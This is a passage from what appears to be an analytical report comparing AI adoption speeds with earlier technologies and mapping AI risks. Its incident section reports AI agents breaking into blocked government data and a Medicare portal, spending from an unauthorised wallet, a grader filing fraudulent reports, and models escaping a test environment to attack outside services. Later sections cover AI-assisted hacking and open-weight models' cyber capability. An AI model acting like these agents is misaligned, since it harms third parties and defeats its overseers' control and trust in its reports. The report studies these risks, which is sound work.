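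Much of this use was basic. In 2018, 69% of European firms that used the cloud had their email there and 68% stored files there, while 23% rented computing power to run their own software. By 2025, 85% used the cloud for email. Zolas and colleagues found that American firms were least likely to buy cloud services for data analysis. Eurostat's figures, when combined, show that the share of all European firms renting computing power rose from about 3% in 2014 to only about 6% in 2018, though this was a faster logistic rate than for cloud use overall.

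Caldarola and Fontanelli (2026), in *Scaling Up to the Cloud*, compared the five-year sales growth of French firms that did and did not buy cloud services in 2016 and 2018. They counted firms that bought only cloud email as non-users, because they thought email unlikely to change how a firm works. Cloud users grew faster, and small firms benefited most. The difference in growth was about 15% for firms near the bottom of the size range and 6% for those near the top.

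Firms that were going to grow anyway might also be the ones that buy cloud services. Caldarola and Fontanelli addressed this problem by using lightning strikes, which damage network equipment and slow the spread of broadband. Firms in stormy places are therefore less likely to use the cloud, for reasons that should have little to do with their prospects. The researchers' results held up under this test. This is decent evidence, though lightning could affect a firm's growth in other ways, such as by disrupting the rest of its digital operations.

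The extra benefit to small firms came entirely from renting software, such as accounting or customer-management programs, not from renting storage or processing power. It appeared only in firms that already had digital capabilities, which Caldarola and Fontanelli measured by the firms' use of other digital technologies. Small firms that rented software shifted their workforce towards IT and management jobs and away from clerical and manual ones. So renting may have spared small firms the cost of equipment, but they still needed people who could fit the software into the business. In the French sample, cloud users still averaged 941 employees in 2018, against 182 for non-users.

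### Electric motors in factories

Electrification is the standard example of a general-purpose technology that took decades to deliver large benefits. In an 1880 factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand where belts from the shaft could reach them, and much of the system kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

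Electric motors took over the job of driving factory machines between about 1880 and 1930 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* divides the change into three stages. Factory owners first used a large motor to turn the old shaft. They then split the machines into groups, each with its own smaller motor and shorter shaft. Finally, they removed the shafts and put a motor on every machine.

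Electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but Devine thinks it mattered more that factories got more output from the same labour and capital. Most of that gain required the final stage, in which each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping its neighbours. Buildings no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so they could be lighter and spread over a single floor. In 1900, an electrified factory probably still looked like a steam factory with a different engine.

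In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the slow spread of electric motors to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. By his account, electric motors supplied slightly less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery around 1900, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. That implies a logistic rate of about 0.15 a year, nearly the same as for cloud computing in Europe. Manufacturing productivity growth then jumped in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motors.

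*The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay, quotes David, who blamed the delay largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Fast-growing industries electrified early because they were building new factories anyway. Owners with a working steam plant had less reason to hurry. Architects and engineers also had to work out, trade by trade, how to lay out a factory without shafts.

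Late adoption was therefore partly rational here too, but for a different reason than in trucking. The quarry had little use for tracking its trucks and might never have any, whereas the owner of an old textile mill could well have had a use for electric motors but had already paid for equipment that worked. That kind of delay ends when the old equipment wears out, and many firms may then switch within a few years of one another.

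### Is AI spreading faster?

The table compares the three technologies with AI. The last column shows how long each would take to go from 10% to 50% adoption at its measured rate.

| Technology and measure | Start | End | Rate (b) | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, share of US truck-tractors | 11.1%, 1992 | 24.9%, 1997 | 0.20 | 11 |
| Cloud, share of EU firms | 17.8%, 2014 | 52.7%, 2025 | 0.15 | 15 |
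| Electric motors, share of US factory power | About 5%, 1900 | About 50%, 1920 | 0.15 | 15 |
| AI, share of EU firms | 13%, 2024 | 20%, 2025 | 0.51 | 4 |
| AI, share of US firms | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Generative AI, share of US workers using it daily | 9.1%, November 2024 | 12.0%, November 2025 | 0.31 | 7 |

The fairest comparison is between cloud computing and AI in the European Union, because the figures for both come from Eurostat's surveys of firms. Cloud use rose from 19% of firms in 2014 to 26% in 2018. AI use rose by the same seven percentage points in one year, from 13% to 20%. The rate for AI is based on that one year and on rounded figures, so it could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.59, but even the low end is nearly three times the rate for cloud.

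Truck tracking's rate of 0.2 is not directly comparable with AI's 0.5, because Hubbard's figures count trucks and the AI figures count firms. A haulier that fitted tracking to one of its 50 trucks would add almost nothing to the share of trucks with tracking, whereas a firm of 50 people in which one team uses a chatbot counts fully as an AI user. Hubbard notes that some firms equipped part of their fleet early and more of it later, so his figures reflect how much each firm used tracking as well as how many firms used it. David's figures for electric motors also reflect both, because they measure the motors' share of factory power.

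Daily use of AI by workers, which grew at 0.31 a year, is the best match for the measures of tracking and electric motors. On that comparison, AI use is deepening one and a half to two times as fast as use of those technologies did. Counting firms instead gives a threefold difference.

Early growth can also be a poor guide to later growth. Bloom and Pierri's figures imply that American cloud use grew at 0.54 a year between 2010 and 2016, when it was below 7%. That is slightly faster than AI use is growing now. The European series, which begins at 17.8%, grew at less than a third of the American rate. Cloud adoption may have slowed as it spread, but the gap could also come from differences in countries and definitions. It is therefore safer to compare technologies at similar shares, as the table mostly does.

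Newer technologies have long been arriving faster than older ones, so it is no surprise that AI should be faster than electricity. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This lag does not include the time a technology takes to spread among a country's firms once it has arrived there.

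Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. Something similar may be happening among firms. If so, the long-run trend towards faster adoption suggests that AI will reach late adopters sooner than earlier technologies did, but not that they will depend on it sooner.

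### Where the comparison breaks down

The common explanation that firms can rent AI cannot fully account for its quick spread, because firms also rented cloud services and took them up at less than a third of the speed. AI may have spread faster because it arrived after the cloud. Zolas and colleagues found that technologies tend to build on each other. Most firms that used AI or other advanced technologies in 2017 already had digital records and cloud services. A firm that keeps its accounts in rented software may get an AI assistant in the next update, while one that keeps them on paper has to take several steps first.

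This would also mean that AI adoption could slow down once the well-prepared firms have adopted it. In 2025, 47% of EU firms bought no cloud services. Eurostat also found that 29% of small and medium-sized firms used three or fewer of the 12 digital technologies it uses to rate firms. If AI and cloud use both kept growing at their present rates, more EU firms would use AI than cloud services from about 2029. That is possible, since anyone with a browser can use a chatbot, but the French evidence suggests that firms without digital capabilities would gain little from doing so.

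As with electricity, the large gains from AI probably require firms to reorganise. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is doing roughly what factory owners did when they used an electric motor to turn the old shaft. David accepted that the comparison between electricity and information technology has limits if taken literally. Firms adopting AI have less old equipment to write off. They would mostly have to replace software, procedures and staff skills, some of which can change faster than a factory building. That could make adoption faster, but AI is also improving so quickly that firms have a reason to delay rebuilding their operations around today's version, as the investment model discussed earlier predicts.

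The biggest difference is that AI may be able to do some of the work of fitting itself into a firm. An AI system can write code to connect a firm's old databases, convert its records and draft new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not design a factory and a tracking computer could not write the software that made its data useful to dispatchers. Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that capable systems will help with their own deployment is therefore plausible. Such help is directly relevant to some of the delays in the three cases, since truck dispatchers were waiting partly for better software and many small French firms lacked technical skill.

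Other causes of delay would remain. Some firms would still have no use for the technology, as was true of many short-haul truckers. Managers would still have to trust the system and decide who answers for its mistakes. Cheaper integration would make it more attractive for a firm to replace working equipment it had just bought, but would not recover the money already spent. People would also have to learn new ways of working, although a good AI system could teach them.

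If daily use grew as fast as occasional use, half of American workers would use generative AI daily in late 2029 instead of about 2032. Daily use catching up with occasional use would be one sign that AI was easing its own adoption, but this had not started by November 2025. The figures are a year old, though, and describe individual workers' habits, so they would not reflect AI use at a firm that had rebuilt a process so thoroughly that hardly anyone needed to open a chatbot.

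## Where does AI risk sit while most firms have barely adopted it?

A firm that barely uses AI can't do much harm with it, so slow adoption is keeping some AI risks small, but others are growing anyway. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and fraud; malfunctions, which range from unreliable answers to loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. These categories are based on the kind of harm, so they don't separate the risks that depend on adoption from those that don't. Malfunctions, for example, include both an unreliable diagnostic tool, which does more damage as more hospitals use it, and a model that escapes its developer's control, which could do damage before any hospital has bought it.

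Suppose ordinary firms froze their use of AI at today's level while developers kept building models. Workplace mistakes by AI tools and job losses from AI would roughly level off. Accidents inside AI companies and attacks by criminals using AI could still become more frequent. Both can harm firms that have never used AI, so it isn't obvious that waiting has made those firms safer.

### Developers' own use of AI

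Anthropic has handed most of its programming to its own model, Claude. In press accounts of *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's mid-2026 report on its own work, Claude's share of the company's code is 80% (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or over 90% (The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). A later securities filing put the share for September above 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). By contrast, two thirds of ordinary American adopters use AI only to assist with tasks that people still do.

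Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, though. According to the same filing, the code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times its 2024 level. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe AI was making its research even twice as fast.

The share of research that Claude leads is a better guide. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is less certain than a count of code.

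A standard formula from computing helps to connect these figures. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

With f, the share of work that AI leads, at 26%, the speed-up is about 1.3 if Claude is ten times as fast as people. A faster Claude could not raise this above 1.35, because people would still do the other 74% at their old speed. The true figure may be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but the estimate fits Anthropic's view that its research has sped up by less than a factor of two. This could change quickly if AI led more of the work. With AI still ten times as fast as people, the speed-up would be 1.8 if AI led half of the work and 5.3 if it led nine tenths.

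How far the share can rise depends largely on whether AI can judge what to try next. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with that of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97% in about a week, while two human researchers improved it by 23%. Both experiments were Anthropic's own. However, the Institute notes that outside benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August 2026.

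The Institute warns that automating AI research could bring risks forward and leave people overseeing less of the work. Anthropic has a similar worry about misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developer did not want. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that if models build other models, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood".

All of this can happen before ordinary firms adopt AI. Their payments help fund the research, but a developer can use a new model internally as soon as it is good enough, whatever its customers are doing. The Institute also warns that a company whose internal models were far ahead of everyone else's could gain a great deal of economic power. Slow adoption would probably make that worse, since other firms would make little use even of the models they could buy.

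### What misbehaving agents have done

The risk inside AI developers is already real. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents broke instructions or did things nobody had authorised, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, and the company typically found or disclosed them months later.

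In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to finish its task. Both agents' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical, but both went ahead.

OpenAI also uses AI models to grade other models' work, and these graders have not been reliable. The one that assessed the hospital task did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. In October, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks OpenAI's training may have rewarded successful cheating, because a grader that does not notice a cheat rewards it. If so, automating oversight along with research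 could produce more of the behaviour that oversight is meant to catch.

The most serious known episode came in July. Several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Progress adds that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents. Other episodes were closer to vandalism. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a wiki for German software developers, an incident the company had not disclosed to the public. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

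The breach of an Australian government health portal has the fullest public record, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

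The first attempt to tell the victim came 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. The evidence became available only after OpenAI had searched its own records and shared what it found.

The breach seems to have done little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted data, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said much the same about personal information. The known consequences are repairs, a taskforce, a rapid review and considerable official alarm. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

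The nineteen published cases are probably a small part of the total. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. The review that found the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If those figures describe roughly the same activity, which is a big assumption, between one run in 10,000 and one in a million went wrong in a way worth examining.

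That range suggests how this risk might grow with adoption. At a rate of one in 100,000 tasks, a firm that gives agents 5,000 tasks a year would see one such episode every 20 years and would hardly think about it. A million firms like it would produce 50,000 episodes a year, about as many as the developers are now examining. The rate for ordinary firms should be lower, because the agent in the Medicare case lacked the safeguards of public models. OpenAI has also since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should prevent some repeats at the company itself. But agents already cause trouble for their users too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone.

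For now, developers run enough agents to cause incidents even without adoption by other firms. The victims don't need to have adopted AI either. The German wiki and the Medicare portal were exposed because they were on the internet.

### Attackers have less reason to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor are calm about the pace of economic change but less so about misuse. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, they concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their hopes for containing misuse depend instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do.

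Attackers lack most of the reasons firms have to delay adopting AI. Criminals can rent a model for an afternoon, so they lose almost nothing when a newer one comes out, and they can tolerate a failure rate that no bank would accept.

AI also changes who is worth attacking. An attempt pays if

chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attempt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal could extort $5,000 from a small firm and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. An attempt is then worth up to $50. If it takes $200 of a skilled person's time, the firm is too small to be worth attacking. If software can do the same work for $5, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though nothing about the firm has changed.

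There is now evidence that attackers are using AI this way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools built for testing defences with either illegally resold access to commercial models or cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The main finding of the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), was that none of the weaknesses were new. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen.

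The NCSC did not quantify the rise. The nearest thing to a count comes from Japan's privacy regulator. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count also includes those that did not, and a single breach at a supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers. In the United States, Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Such a warning shows that investigators have seen a pattern, but it does not measure how large the pattern is.

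The change seems to have been quick. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) describes a warning in early November from the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. At that point, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering. The agency reported its marked rise three weeks later. The experts and the agency may have been measuring different things, since attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones. Still, the evidence on attackers changed within weeks, while surveys of ordinary firms took most of a year to show adoption rising by seven percentage points.

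If good practice stops nearly all of these attacks, the risk depends less on how many firms use AI than on how many have neglected ordinary security. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, according to *Cyber chief* (2026), a summary of its warning. AI also helps defenders somewhat. Horne pointed out that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and a firm that takes years to adopt new software may also be slow to update what it has.

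Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic. They note that free tools have for years found software flaws far faster than any person could, and that defenders ended up using them to good effect. That history is more reassuring for a large software company than for the schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call under-defended. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) adds that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses nothing when an agent breaks the target system, whereas a hospital whose security agent breaks a live system causes the outage it was trying to prevent.

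For cyberattacks, slow adoption can increase the risk. If ordinary firms froze their use of AI, attackers would keep improving while many defenders would not. Even if AI has added "nothing new" to these attacks so far, that may not last. On 1 December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations.

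Biological weapons are a more severe form of the same problem, though there is much less evidence about them. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make these harder to obtain, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Neither argument depends on how many ordinary firms use AI.

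### Are late adopters safer?

Waiting does protect a firm from harms that come from its own use of AI. A clinic without an AI diagnostic tool can't receive a wrong diagnosis from one. A clinic that waits can also learn from earlier adopters. For example, hospitals that came later to Epic's sepsis tool could read about the false alarms that the first hospitals had to deal with.

It is almost self-evident that a firm with fewer AI systems will have fewer accidents with them, but this covers only systems the firm has chosen to install. Late adopters might also learn from early adopters' mistakes, but nobody appears to have compared how often the two groups suffer AI failures. This benefit also depends on early adopters publishing their mistakes. OpenAI took months to find and disclose many of its own cases, and an ordinary company has even less reason to disclose an embarrassing failure.

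AI-assisted attacks rely on familiar weaknesses, so poorly defended organisations should suffer most. It is reasonable to infer that late adopters are more exposed, but none of the autumn figures break victims down by whether they used AI. A firm that is behind on AI isn't necessarily behind on security, and one that has put little of its business online gives attackers fewer targets.

There is better evidence that staff use AI before their employers adopt it. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. These operators are cautious adopters with strict regulators, yet interviewees at 26 of the 27 said staff were using public AI tools that the organisation had not approved, a practice known as shadow AI.

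On its own, that count means less than it seems to. If each employee has a chance p of using an unapproved tool, the chance that at least one of n employees does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is just 1%, the probability is about 10% for a firm of ten people and over 99% for one of 500. Of the 27 operators, 24 had more than 100 employees, so it would have been surprising if many had no unapproved use. The interviewees' descriptions are more informative. Some said 80 or 90% of staff used unapproved tools, and most described the practice as routine. The one organisation that reported none had blocked unapproved tools early, but it may have failed to detect their use, since several interviewees warned that bans push people onto their own phones.

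Slow adoption was one cause of unapproved AI use. Some operators plan in cycles of four or five years, and in several of them staff had settled into using public tools before management had a policy or an approved alternative. Providing an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, reduced this use but did not end it. So an organisation can count as a late adopter in a survey while much of its workforce is already using AI. Regulators who look only at official deployments would miss this use, and the organisation might have no record of it to consult after something went wrong.

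The harm reported so far has been minor. Employees had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public chatbots, and one upload of code containing personal information was a privacy breach. At one organisation, data-leak monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Interviewees generally played down the consequences, and none reported unapproved agents or any use in safety-critical systems. But the interviewees were senior managers describing their own organisations, so they may have missed some use or had reasons to play it down. Few of the operators were small, so the study is much better evidence about slow-moving organisations than about small firms.

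The Census Bureau's figures, which cover a broader range of firms, are consistent with this. They imply that at least 5% of American firms had workers who used AI in their tasks while the firm reported no business use, although some of those workers may have had permission.

AI can also arrive inside software that a firm already has. Several of the Australian interviewees said that suppliers had switched on AI features in products their organisations were using, and that security teams found out afterwards. This evidence is thin, a handful of remarks in a single study, but if the practice is common, it weakens the protection that late adopters get from waiting. A single update could turn thousands of firms that had decided to hold off on AI into users on the same day.

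Shared dependence on a few suppliers is a different kind of exposure, because it affects whether failures happen together more than how often they happen. If 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance a year that their scheduling system will fail, and the systems are independent, about ten fail in a typical year and there are almost never more than 25 failures. If all 1,000 rely on a single model, there are no failures in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year every system fails at once. Both cases average ten failures a year, but in the second, no neighbouring clinics are still running normally to cover for the ones that fail.

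The concern that a failure at one AI supplier could stop work at many firms is mostly theoretical for now. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that the approved tool was most often Copilot and the unapproved one most often ChatGPT, which suggests that organisations are converging on the same few products. This finding does not show that such a failure has happened. Most firms could still drop their AI tools without much trouble, so a failure in 2026 would probably be an inconvenience. It would become dangerous as firms came to depend more on AI, and late adopters would then be joining many others who already relied on the same suppliers.

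The table sorts these risks by whether they would keep growing if ordinary firms stopped adopting AI.

| Risk | Where it sits | Dependence on adoption by ordinary firms |
|---|---|---|
| Models in development escape control or attack outsiders | Frontier developers | None directly; their customers' payments help to fund the work |
| AI research speeds up with less human oversight | Frontier developers | None directly; their customers' payments help to fund the work |
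| One company gains outsized power from its internal models | Frontier developers | Probably negative: the gap widens if others adopt slowly |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Attackers, with victims anywhere online | Low, and negative where AI would have improved defences |
| Help with biological weapons | Attackers | None |
| Staff leak data through unapproved tools | Deployers and firms that have not officially adopted AI | Partial: staff often start before the firm does |
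| Unreliable tools, or agents that exceed their instructions at work | Deployers | High: grows with the number of tasks firms give to AI |
| Job losses | Deployers | High: grows with depth of use |
| Many firms fail at once through a shared supplier | Suppliers and their customers | High: grows with depth of use and with the concentration of suppliers |

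## How long does a new capability stay with a few developers?

A criminal gang can't use a hacking skill that exists only on Anthropic's or OpenAI's computers. It has to wait until it can rent, download or steal a model that has the skill, and defenders can use the wait to prepare. Most recent estimates put the wait for a downloadable model at two to seven months. How fast ordinary firms adopt AI has almost no effect on that wait.

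### Why some rules expire

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two possible targets for AI rules. One is the frontier, meaning the best system of the day, which costs more to build every year. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid, which may be extremely expensive to reach the first time but soon becomes cheap.

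*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that achieving a given benchmark score becomes five to ten times cheaper each year, while running models at the frontier becomes three to 18 times more expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, although this spending also covers serving customers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3 as an example of how much less it can cost to catch up. OpenAI trained that language model in 2020 for at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

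A rule that restricts access to a fixed capability therefore has a limited life. Suppose the capability costs C to build today, the cost falls by a factor of r each year, and a hostile group can spend B. The group can afford to build it after

T = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years

Mosaic's figure implies an r of about 3.2. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years. If it cost $1 billion today, the rule would last only two years longer.

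Regulators could try to keep such a rule effective by applying it to smaller and smaller developers. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule written in 2020 for models of that size would have covered one developer at first and dozens by 2024. The researchers warn that such rules could someday apply to individual citizens.

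A frontier rule that covers the five developers with the largest training runs each year avoids this, because the number covered stays at five. But it can't control a dangerous capability from last year's frontier once a sixth developer can match it, because the rule doesn't cover that developer.

Toner contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can keep track of enriched uranium because a bomb needs a lot of it. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed that way, but she thinks AI is.

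### The adaptation buffer

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that each of these could be useful, but not that they could work indefinitely. She proposes treating the delay before a capability spreads as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it:

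adaptation buffer = date the capability is widely available − date people can clearly foresee it

Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer, and researchers can lengthen it by spotting a capability earlier. In 2025, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun, though no such attack had happened.

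The buffer is usually shorter than the formula for T suggests, because attackers seldom have to pay for training. Some developers pay for it and then publish the weights. The practical measure of the buffer is therefore how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual method is to find the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's test score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with a general index of AI progress. Epoch AI uses its own index. So does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, but that index covers only hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

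The most detailed public tests of AI models' hacking ability come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 separate tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. It also had models attack simulated company networks. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds results from three harder networks for the leading open-weight model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

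| Source | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 when the weights came out, 3 by December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best US model | General | About 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
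| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 |

These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably partly because developers can tune their models to the tests they can see. But AISI built its own tests, which should reduce this problem, and its staff think they slightly underestimated the open models because they did little to get the best performance from them.

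There's no clear trend either. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed and has since roughly held. On Raschka's general index, though, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

The lag also varies a lot between capabilities, which a single figure doesn't show. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. It also surpassed Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. If no other open-weight model had matched Fable 5 sooner, its new capabilities had stayed closed for 148 days. A capability that appears just after an open developer has finished a model stays closed until the next open model.

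All these estimates count from a closed model's public release, but Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them about the model before releasing it.

### What happens to a task that costs $1,000?

Falling prices widen access further. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

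The 13-fold figure is an average. The cost of matching a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. For a task that costs $1,000 today, the table compares a steady 13-fold yearly fall with one that starts at the 75-fold rate and slows steadily to the 4.7-fold rate over two years. The last row uses the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*.

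| Annual fall in cost | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold throughout | $1,000 | $77 | $5.92 | $0.46 |
| 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | $1,000 | $27 | $2.84 | $0.60 |
| 5-fold throughout | $1,000 | $200 | $40 | $8 |

Even the slowest path turns a $1,000 task into an $8 one within three years.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Doing well on a benchmark is not the same as breaking into a real system, and most business tasks also need a person to check the result. That checking won't get 13 times cheaper every year. But an attacker can check an exploit by running it, so the cost of attacks may follow the benchmarks more closely than the cost of office work does.

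The provider of a closed model can refuse requests and ban customers, so a low price alone does not end the buffer. Open-weight models lack those controls and are often cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5. It put the cost at 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability released five months later. Attackers don't need to rent a server to run a model that fits on a consumer graphics card, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models this small match the frontier within a year.

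### Distillation

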